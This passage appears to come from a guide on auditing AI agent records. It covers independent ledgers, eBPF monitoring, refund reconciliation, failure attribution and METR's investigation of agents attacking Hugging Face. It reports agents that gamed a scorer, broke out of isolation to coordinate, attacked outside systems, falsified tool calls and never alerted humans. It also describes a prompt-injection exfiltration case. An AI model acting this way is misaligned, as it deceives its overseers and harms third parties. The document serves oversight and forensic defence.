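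Asking a capable model to review the refund trace would be a poor way for the shop to check whether the trace is genuine, though it is a reasonable way to find out what went wrong.

### A second account from outside the harness

Dai and colleagues' remedy was to record two things that every harness must do: send text to a model and act on other systems. One program sat between the harness and the model and copied every request and reply. Another logged every process that started and every file that changed. Together, the programs produced a *ledger* that the harness couldn't edit.

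Software then split the ledger and the harness's record into small units, such as one passage of model text, the arguments of one tool call or the output of one tool, and compared them in both directions. Units found only in the ledger were omissions from the record. Units found only in the record had been invented or changed, and the researchers call the search for these the *reverse check*.

The comparison found every falsehood in the 28 false aider records. The researchers then altered copies of other records and tested whether the comparison could find the changes without the originals.

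| Records | Alterations found | Unaltered records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with DeepSeek, five agents | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exemptions named beforehand |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, three agents | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, two more agents | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The low false-alarm figure for the DeepSeek runs should be treated with caution because it relies on exemptions, some of which the researchers added after reading the records. The exemptions cover text that never passes through the model, most commonly the output of a run's last tool call, and so appears in the record but not in the ledger. With only the exemptions the researchers had named in advance, the reverse check flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records.

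The GPT-5.5 runs are better evidence, because the researchers fixed all the rules before those records existed. The reverse check flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The comparison in the other direction flagged 15, all of them SWE-agent records that did lack tool calls. The reverse check's rules were still strict enough to flag mismatched records, since it flagged all 199 unaltered records that the researchers compared with the ledger of a different run.

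The figure of 52 for the two later agents depends on a correction. The original scoring script couldn't read one agent's database export properly and found only three of the agent's eight omissions. After the researchers decoded the export, the same comparison found all eight.

An attacker who knew the comparison rules found a way to get false entries past them, and a small change to the rules blocked this method.

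A harness could also pass false results to the model. In another experiment, the researchers changed the output of a failing test to a pass before it reached the model or the record, so the copy of the model traffic contained the same false result as the record. The recorder on the other side had logged the test program's exit code, the number a program returns to report success or failure. The recorder detected the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, and it raised no alarm in 14 normal runs.

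The ledger's operator could still rewrite it, so the researchers looked for a record that the operator didn't control. They retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in the first set of GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the two agents they tested later, the provider returned only 72% and 74% of the calls.

The median added delay was only about one millisecond per model call. The ledger needs to hold only slightly more data than the record, but the researchers' version took up 2.78 times as much space because some harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step.

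These results come from five coding agents on 14 tasks of at most seven minutes each. Agents that run for days or wait for human approval could produce differences that the rules don't handle. The researchers also ran the only test environment and, except in the check against the provider's copies, assumed that its operator was honest. They reported their failed predictions as well as their successful ones, which makes the figures easier to trust, but another team still needs to repeat the work.

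### Second accounts for enterprise platforms

Dai and colleagues didn't test enterprise platforms, but their method should work there too, because a platform's harness also has to call a model and act on other systems. The main difficulty is access. A company that uses Agentforce can't place a recorder between Salesforce's harness and the model, so it has to use records that other parties already keep or put its own recorder at a point it controls.

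| Second account | What it can confirm about the refund | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Payment company's ledger | Amount, card, time and refund number | Refused calls and the customer's request |
| Gateway run by the shop | Each call that reached it, with its arguments | Calls that the harness refused first or sent another way |
| Operating-system observation | Programs started, files opened and connections made | Anything in the vendor's cloud |
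| Model provider's copy | The text the model received and returned | What the tools actually did |

For side effects, the target system's own log is usually the best place to start. The payment company has its own reasons to keep an accurate ledger, and the shop already receives a copy with its statements. The ledger can't confirm the refused first attempt at the €480 refund, because that call never left the platform. The model provider's copy of the prompts and replies could, since one reply would contain the request to pay €480 and the next prompt would probably contain the refusal. Dai and colleagues found SWE-agent's missing calls the same way, because the harness had sent its refusals to the model but hadn't saved them.

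A gateway can help auditors detect missing records by numbering the calls. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for forensic records of agents, numbers the calls on each channel separately. If the records skip from call 411 to call 413, an auditor knows that the record of call 412 is missing. This works only for channels that the recorder observes, so a payment that bypasses the gateway leaves no gap in the numbering.

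#### Observing the operating system

For an agent on the shop's own servers, the operating system can provide a more detailed second account. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a recorder built with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, verified programs inside the core of the operating system. The recorder reads messages between the agent and the model as they pass through the encryption library, where they are in plain text. It also records the programs the agent starts, the files it opens and the network connections it makes. Developers don't have to change the agent's code.

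AgentSight links the model's replies to these events by tracking which program started which, looking for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and searching for the same filename, command or web address in both. A second language model then reviews the combined sequence for suspicious behaviour.

In one test, a coding agent had to download and build a program. The program's instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden command, and the agent sent a system file listing the machine's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events, merged them into 37 and rated the run as a likely attack. A trace that contained only "execute script: success" would have omitted most of this.

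The evidence for AgentSight's accuracy is a few such cases, with no count of false alarms or missed attacks. The slowdown it causes is better measured, though only on three programming tasks with three runs each. It averaged 2.9% and reached 4.9% in the worst case. AgentSight runs on the same machine as the agent, so whoever administers that machine can switch AgentSight off.

#### When two records have the same source

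*Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns against treating sources as independent merely because they are separate. For example, Microsoft's Defender, Purview and admin centre can all display the same run, but they receive it from the same spans. If the harness reports €48 instead of €480, any of them that shows the amount will show €48, so their agreement is not evidence that the amount is correct.

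A gateway from the platform vendor can reveal a bug in the harness, but it doesn't help much if the shop suspects the vendor. For each pair of records, the shop should ask whether one fault or one dishonest person could have made both wrong.

The model provider's copy is independent of most platform vendors, but there may be no copy to compare if the provider has agreed not to store data. If the platform vendor holds the account with the provider, the company using the platform can't retrieve the copies itself. Its contract should require the vendor to hand them over and say how quickly.

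### Reconciling 1,000 refunds with 987 recorded calls

*Reconciliation* means matching two accounts entry by entry and explaining every difference. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) defines a precise test for agents, which compares the changes that happened in the target system with the actions that the log lists as successful. The log passes if both contain the same operations on the same targets, the same number of times. A pass rules out logged actions that never happened, calls that failed silently and actions that reached the wrong target.

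This test needs two changes for refunds. In the paper, D comes from the same software that writes the log, so the shop should get it from the payment company instead. The shop should also compare amounts, because a refund of €48 and one of €480 are the same operation on the same order.

Suppose the payment company's ledger for September lists 1,000 refunds under the refund agent's credential, while the agent's trace has 987 successful refund calls. The obvious conclusion is that the platform failed to record 13 refunds. To check this, the shop matches the entries by refund number, order, amount and card:

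```
in both accounts:          979
in the ledger only:         21   (1,000 − 979)
in the agent's trace only:   8   (987 − 979)
```

The accounts disagree on 29 entries. The figure of 13 is only the difference between 21 and 8.

| Entries | Ledger only | Trace only | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started on 31 August, paid on 1 September | 4 | – | Harmless; the call is in August's trace |
| Accepted on 30 September, paid on 1 October | – | 4 | Harmless; the payment is in October's ledger |
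| Different amounts | 3 | 3 | The payment tool converted the amount wrongly |
| Second payment for the same order | 5 | – | The harness retried after a timeout, and the trace merged the attempts |
| Refund by an employee's script | 6 | – | The script used the agent's credential |
| No call in any trace | 3 | – | Unknown |
| No payment in any ledger | – | 1 | The trace reports a success that didn't happen |
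| Total | 21 | 8 | |

Eight of the 29 entries are harmless, and the shop can clear them by including a few days on either side of the month. The others need different responses. The shop has paid five customers twice and three the wrong amount. One customer is still waiting for money the agent told her was on its way. The six refunds by the employee's script aren't the agent's, so the shop should give the agent a credential that nothing else uses.

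The three refunds without a recorded call are the most serious, because they could mean that the platform lost records or that someone stole the credential. The gateway's log or the model provider's copy can help to determine which happened. If either contains a request from the model to refund the same amount for the same order at that time, the platform probably lost the record. If neither does, the shop should replace the credential and look for an intruder.

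Excluding the six refunds made by the script, 994 refunds came, or may have come, from the agent. The trace has an entry for 986 of them, or 99.2%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure, even though three of the entries have the wrong amount and the trace omits second payments to five customers.

The shop has to compare individual entries even when the totals match. If the trace had omitted one real refund and included one that never happened, both accounts would still list 1,000 refunds.

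It should also decide in advance which differences count as harmless. Dai and colleagues' 37 flagged records show that a comparison looks much cleaner once someone writes exemptions for whatever it flagged. Exemptions can also hide real changes. In one of their tests, the check detected a falsified test result, but an exemption for shortened outputs overrode the finding. If the shop ignores every mismatch near the end of a month, a dishonest employee can hide a refund by issuing it then. Requiring a matching entry in the neighbouring month prevents this.

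A perfect match would still cover only the payments. The shop can check approvals the same way, by comparing the approval numbers in the trace with those in its own approval system. To check refused calls, it needs the model provider's copy or a gateway that makes the refusals itself.

The shop should run the comparison every day, before the platform's short export and search periods run out. If it waits until the end of the quarter, it may still find an unexplained refund from early September in the payment ledger, but the conversation that could explain it may be gone.

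## Reconstructing an incident and assigning responsibility

The comparison of September's refunds showed the shop which payments had gone wrong, but not how each mistake happened or who should bear the cost. An investigator puts the records in order, looks for the step that made the run harmful, and decides which person or company is responsible for that step. Assigning responsibility also depends on contracts and job descriptions, which traces don't contain.

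### One failed refund, several possible culprits

Suppose a customer asks for a €320 refund on a broken coffee machine. She says she has closed the card she paid with and gives a bank account instead.

| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer asks for the money and says the card is closed | Customer |
| 2 | The harness shortens the long conversation and drops the remark about the card | Platform vendor |
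| 3 | The agent requests a refund to the original card | Shop, which set up the agent |
| 4 | A supervisor approves the request without opening the customer's message | Shop |
| 5 | The payment company sends €320 to the closed card | Payment company |

Engineers call step 2 *compaction*. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which compaction kept, on average, only 17% of the constraints users had set.

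The first visible mistake is the request in step 3, so an investigator who stops there will blame the model. If the platform kept the exact prompt, the investigator can see that the model never received the remark about the card. They can then trace the error to step 2 by comparing the prompt with the customer's message.

Researchers disagree about which step to call decisive. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, choose the earliest action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, which here is the compaction. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, also consider each component's job, and attribute the failure to a later step if the component responsible for that step was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it. Under their rule, the decisive step is the approval if checking the customer's message was part of the supervisor's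 job. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) avoids some of this confusion by distinguishing the step where a run first went off course from the step whose correction would have made it succeed.

Neither rule settles who should pay. The vendor's software lost the remark, but the vendor may have warned its customers to store payment instructions in a separate field. The supervisor approved the refund, but the shop may have given her 40 requests an hour and a screen that hid the original message. The shop owes the customer the money regardless, because she bought the machine from the shop. Whether the shop can recover its loss from the vendor depends on their contract. Shah and Kathrotia likewise distinguish finding the technical cause of a failure from assigning legal or organisational responsibility for it.

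### How often models find the decisive step

Most tests of failure attribution use Who&When, a 2025 collection of 184 failed runs in which people labelled the decisive step and the agent that took it. The best of the three methods originally tested on it found the exact step in 14.2% of cases. Newer methods do much better, although people still quote that figure.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to find the decisive step in a failed run. To produce training examples, another model went through each failed run from the start, replaced one action at a time with a corrected one, and reran everything after it. The first replacement that led to success marked the decisive step. The researchers also planted errors in successful runs, so they already knew which step was at fault. On the Who&When benchmark, their model outperformed Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro by up to 18%.

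*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) raised the share of exact matches to 52.7%. In its method, a model maps which steps used information from earlier ones, marks suspicious steps and traces what each one affected. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another overlooked a film in the table during a comparison at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. DeFA traced the total back through the comparison to the table. Because the table was correct, it identified step 16 as the source of the error, as the human annotators had.

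When Deng and colleagues gave three recent models a whole run and a simple prompt asking for the decisive step, the models were right only 15% to 18% of the time. However, 61% to 73% of their answers were within three steps of the labeled one, compared with 69% to 72% for DeFA. A simple prompt is therefore about as good as DeFA for deciding where to start reading. It is much worse for assigning responsibility, which depends on the exact step. In the coffee machine refund, an error of one step moves the blame from the vendor to the shop.

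DeFA reached 80.3% on 300 runs from a newer collection, Who&When Pro, but the simple prompt also scored about 70% there. Researchers planted the errors in those runs, which probably makes them easier to spot than natural ones. The result of about 50% on the older collection is a better guide to what a company should expect.

Identifying the component that caused a failure is easier than identifying the exact step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found this for every method it tested. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), which used a small model, many predictions for the harder half of the Who&When benchmark were more than 30 steps from the labeled step.

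#### What the record contains makes a difference

The Who&When logs contain what agents wrote but not what they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause of the failure from these logs. They collected 220 failed runs with complete records and tested the effect of removing parts of those records.

| Record given to the model | Right component | Right step |
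|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata, such as the agents' settings | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

The model also had the correct answer to each task. Without that answer, the figures for complete records fell to 59% and 26%. This condition may be closer to an investigation where nobody yet knows what the agent should have done. Letting the model rerun parts of the system to check its diagnoses raised step accuracy from 30% to 33%.

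Shah and Kathrotia found a much larger effect in 120 runs with planted faults. Their program identified the faulty step in 10.8% of runs from OpenTelemetry-style spans and in 16.7% from a log of tool calls. With records of where each piece of text came from, what compaction removed and which approvals applied, it identified the faulty step in 98.3% of runs. Without the records of where text came from, the figure fell to 48.3%. The researchers designed the records to expose the kinds of fault they planted, so 98.3% is far too optimistic for real incidents. But the default trace did badly because it lacked information that an investigation of the coffee machine refund would also need, such as the fact that compaction had dropped the remark about the card.

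### People disagree about the step too

The accuracy figures measure agreement with human labels, although annotators often disagree with each other. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people independently labelled 110 failed runs on difficult programming tasks. In 24 of those runs, no two people chose the same step. The benchmark excludes these 24 runs, so its scores don't measure how well a model handles the most ambiguous cases.

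*CodeTracer* (2026) reports better agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 for identifying the critical step in programming runs, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Its annotators worked backwards from the failed test and asked at each point which earlier decision had led to the error. A shared procedure like this probably improves agreement, but annotators can still agree on the wrong step.

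Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, looked for a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the log. They restarted a programming agent many times from different points in its own failed runs and measured how often it then succeeded:

```
V(t)            = chance of success when the agent continues after step t
drop at step t  = V(t−1) − V(t)
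```

Suppose the shop did this for the €320 refund on a test system. The agent might succeed 80% of the time from the customer's message, 10% after the compaction, 5% after the request and never after the approval. The compaction would then account for 70 of the 80 percentage points lost, and the request and the approval for 5 each.

The researchers restarted the agent 15,576 times from points in 47 failed runs to find the step where its chance of success fell most. Four OpenAI models read the logs and gave 188 answers, of which only 7 named that step. The researchers directly tested 95 of the steps the models named, and the agent's chance of success didn't fall at 64 of them. Two of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also found a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A person with a software engineering background did little better at finding the largest drop, with 2 of 30 correct.

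Restarting the agent at the point indicated by the measured drops raised its expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting it at the point a model had chosen brought no improvement. The drops are estimates, and the researchers confirmed both ends of the largest drop with at least 32 restarts each in only 13 of the 47 runs. All 47 runs came from programming tasks that the agent sometimes solved.

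Many runs also had no single decisive step. About two-thirds of the models' labels were on runs where no single drop accounted for half the loss. A report that names one cause for such a run misrepresents how it failed.

The measure also misses violations that don't lower the chance of success. If the agent breaks the shop's rule by paying a refund without the required approval, the run still succeeds if the customer turns out to deserve the money. An auditor can find the violation by comparing the payment with the approval records.

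A company can use a model's answer as a lead and then test it. In the €320 case, the shop would restore the missing remark on a test system and rerun the agent several times. Exact reruns aren't always possible. Shen and colleagues reproduced 70 of the 94 runs they tried, even though those runs made changes only inside a closed test environment.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The largest public test so far of relying on a developer's own records came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for serious risks, and a contractor from Redwood Research, another research organisation, examine its records during three visits totalling six days. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August 2026.

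The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through an internal software store. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

#### Gaps in the records

OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, METR took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three. OpenAI traced six with a more detailed search. It then repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

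OpenAI invited the investigators back and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time, OpenAI simply searched for every agent that had interacted with the board. METR traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact actions that wrote them. It estimates that the final set of about 1,300 transcripts covers the agents behind well over 95% of the board's messages. Without the comparison, the investigators could have written a coherent account from less than a third of the relevant activity.

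The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them in the time available. METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, for example by running a command that prints the date. To test this method, it hid known times one by one and tried to predict them. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off. One event seemed to have happened before the message board existed, probably because of an error in the order, the estimated time or the label. A company couldn't rely on times like these to determine whether an approval came before a payment.

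Most transcripts were also missing small parts, often because the agent's computing environment had reset and wiped its recent history. METR estimates that the set contains a little over 90% of these agents' activity on the board. In small tests, about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had falsified.

The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request data. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents had materially altered the board by then, but couldn't rule it out.

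#### AI systems as investigators

Three investigators couldn't read 1,300 transcripts that were often millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. The model produced well over a thousand pages. One of its analyses left out a large amount of data, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators noticed some of these errors only after some time and expect they missed others.

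GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, running about 5% of the agents. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent had submitted harmful code to Hugging Face with an innocent description, and the model's analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no evidence that the model lied in its analysis, but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

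Some of the investigators' findings are better supported than others. The message count comes from a copy of the board, and METR could check agents' participation against their transcripts. Accounts of particular agents' goals often rely on passages that GPT-5.6 Sol selected and summarised.

#### What the investigation established

METR reconstructed the attack from the first messages on 8 July to its end on 13 July. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, so they looked for ways to cheat the program that scored the test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR found three to six agents that briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

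This changed the accepted explanation. Weeks earlier, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* had reported that the agents' goal was to steal the test's solutions. Hugging Face's forensic analysis had counted about 17,600 automated actions, but a victim's logs can show only what an intruder did on the victim's own systems.

Responsibility for the attack is less clear. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents with a shared software store that didn't separate them from one another. It had also deliberately switched off filters that METR thinks would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Someone had left working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Correcting any one of these problems might have prevented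 the attack. The investigators couldn't judge OpenAI's safeguards or study how the behaviour arose in training, because the agreed scope excluded both.

### Recorded reasoning as evidence

METR learned about the agents' motives mostly from their recorded *reasoning*, the text a model writes for itself before it acts. Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write the audit records because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Its recorded reasoning may be inaccurate in the same way.

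A company can test the agent's reasoning by changing one fact and rerunning the step several times. If the refund agent regularly pays customers who mention a lawyer and refuses otherwise identical requests, the mention must be influencing the decision, even if the agent's reasoning refers only to the photo of the broken machine.

Investigators had some reason to take the agents' reasoning seriously in the Hugging Face case. The agents wanted to mislead the scorer about their actions but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" A search found no agents planning to manipulate their own reasoning. METR suggests that they may have been unconcerned because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on the content of their reasoning. However, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the search, and an agent that disguised its reasoning well might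 not have mentioned the plan. The result also may not hold for models whose developers reward them for reasoning that looks acceptable.

The agents' reasoning contained facts that were hard to find elsewhere. It showed that they believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved each task. OpenAI hadn't included that check, so much of their behaviour would have looked pointless in a log of actions alone. In another case, an agent puzzled over messages that it had evidently written but didn't remember sending. This helped METR recognise activity that a reset had erased from both the agent's memory and its transcript.

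Outsiders usually see less than METR did. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of reasoning, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only 30 verbatim quotations in the public version, so METR had to paraphrase others. Staufer and colleagues found that customers of some agents get only a summary of the reasoning. A summary might reduce "the supervisor will probably approve, so I can pay now" to "considered the approval".

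Companies should keep the original text of the agent's reasoning when their vendor provides it, with the same access limits as customers' messages. Investigators can use it to decide where to look, but they have to confirm it against other records. For the €320 refund, the agent's reasoning might include "no other payment details given". By comparing the exact prompt with the customer's message, an investigator would find that the customer had given other details, but that they were missing from the text the model received.

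### Who set the terms of the investigation

Shortly before its work at OpenAI began, METR published a list of what outside investigators need. According to The Decoder's summary, METR then received considerably less than it had listed.

| What METR wanted for a thorough investigation | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had deactivated |
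| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; how the behaviour arose was out of scope |

OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had requested on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted.

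Critics thought six days and three investigators were far too few for an incident of this size. They also objected to the dates because, according to OpenAI's public account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. Others pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol would fail as an analyst in the situation investigators most need to detect, where models cooperate to deceive people.

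The most serious objection concerned the investigators' independence, because OpenAI decided what they could see and publish and could refuse to invite them next time. METR acknowledges part of this problem. It writes that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders influenced its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions. Some critics would prefer a law that requires access after severe incidents, with investigators as independent as those who examine air crashes.

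METR, which took no fee, nevertheless calls the exercise "an excellent precedent". It credits OpenAI with sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and making staff available at a busy time. OpenAI also invited the investigators back when they reported that the data was incomplete, which suggests it was not trying to hide the facts.

METR's praise is fair if the alternative was a report by OpenAI alone. The investigators measured what was missing and obtained better records as a result. But the critics are right that readers shouldn't treat the report as a verdict on OpenAI's conduct, since the investigation didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the attack. Voluntary access is also a weak basis for future cases, because a company with more to hide can refuse to give it.

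### What to put in the vendor's contract

A shop in dispute with its platform vendor would be in a similar position to METR's, because the vendor holds most of the evidence and has an interest in the outcome. The time to agree on access is before anything goes wrong. The shop would need at least these rights:

| Right | What the clause should cover |
|---|---|
| Export | Complete runs that match a search the shop chooses, with the exact prompts, refused calls and a time for every step |
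| Notice of logging defects | The affected record types and dates, and how to identify affected runs, even if the vendor has already fixed the fault |
| Preservation on request | All copies of the named runs, the vendor's internal logs about them, and the versions of the model, prompt and harness |
| Access for an outside investigator | Unredacted records, staff who understand the logging, and a test system that can rerun the agent |

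The shop should decide how records are searched for exports, because even a vendor acting in good faith may provide an incomplete selection. OpenAI's first selection contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The clause could also require the vendor to state how it searched and what it knows is missing, so that the shop can repeat METR's test with a sample of refund numbers from the payment company's ledger.

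A vendor with no duty to give notice may decide that customers don't need to know about a defect, as Microsoft did with the Copilot audit flaw. The notice clause should set a deadline that runs from the day the vendor confirms the defect, with a short extension if the vendor needs time to prepare a fix.

Evidence has to be preserved quickly, before resets, routine deletion or repairs change it. The shop might ask the vendor to confirm within 24 hours that it has copied the records. The request should name particular runs, since data protection law limits how much the shop may keep. It should also cover the model. OpenAI may have had good security reasons to deactivate its research model, but the investigators then couldn't test how it behaved. If the platform uses another company's model, the vendor can promise access only if its contract with that company allows it.

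The contract should specify who chooses and pays an outside investigator and what the investigator may publish. The vendor can reasonably withhold other customers' data and details of unrepaired security flaws, but it shouldn't be able to remove a finding merely because it is embarrassing. A workable clause would list the permitted reasons for redaction, let the investigator state whether a removal affects the conclusions, and send disagreements to a neutral lawyer or arbitrator. METR's opening statement is a useful model for the investigator's part. The vendor should also have to cooperate whether or not it likes the probable result.

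A small company probably can't negotiate all four rights with Microsoft or Salesforce. It should prioritize export, which it can use every day without asking anyone for help. Regular exports also reduce its need for preservation, although they don't include the vendor's internal logs. A large customer has more bargaining power and should ask for all four, particularly if its agents move money or make decisions about employees.

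The shop can use an ordinary refund to test whatever rights it obtains. It picks a run from the previous month, requests the complete record and asks an employee who wasn't involved to work out who approved the payment and what the model received. If the employee can't, the shop can ask the vendor for the missing fields while the two companies are still on good terms.
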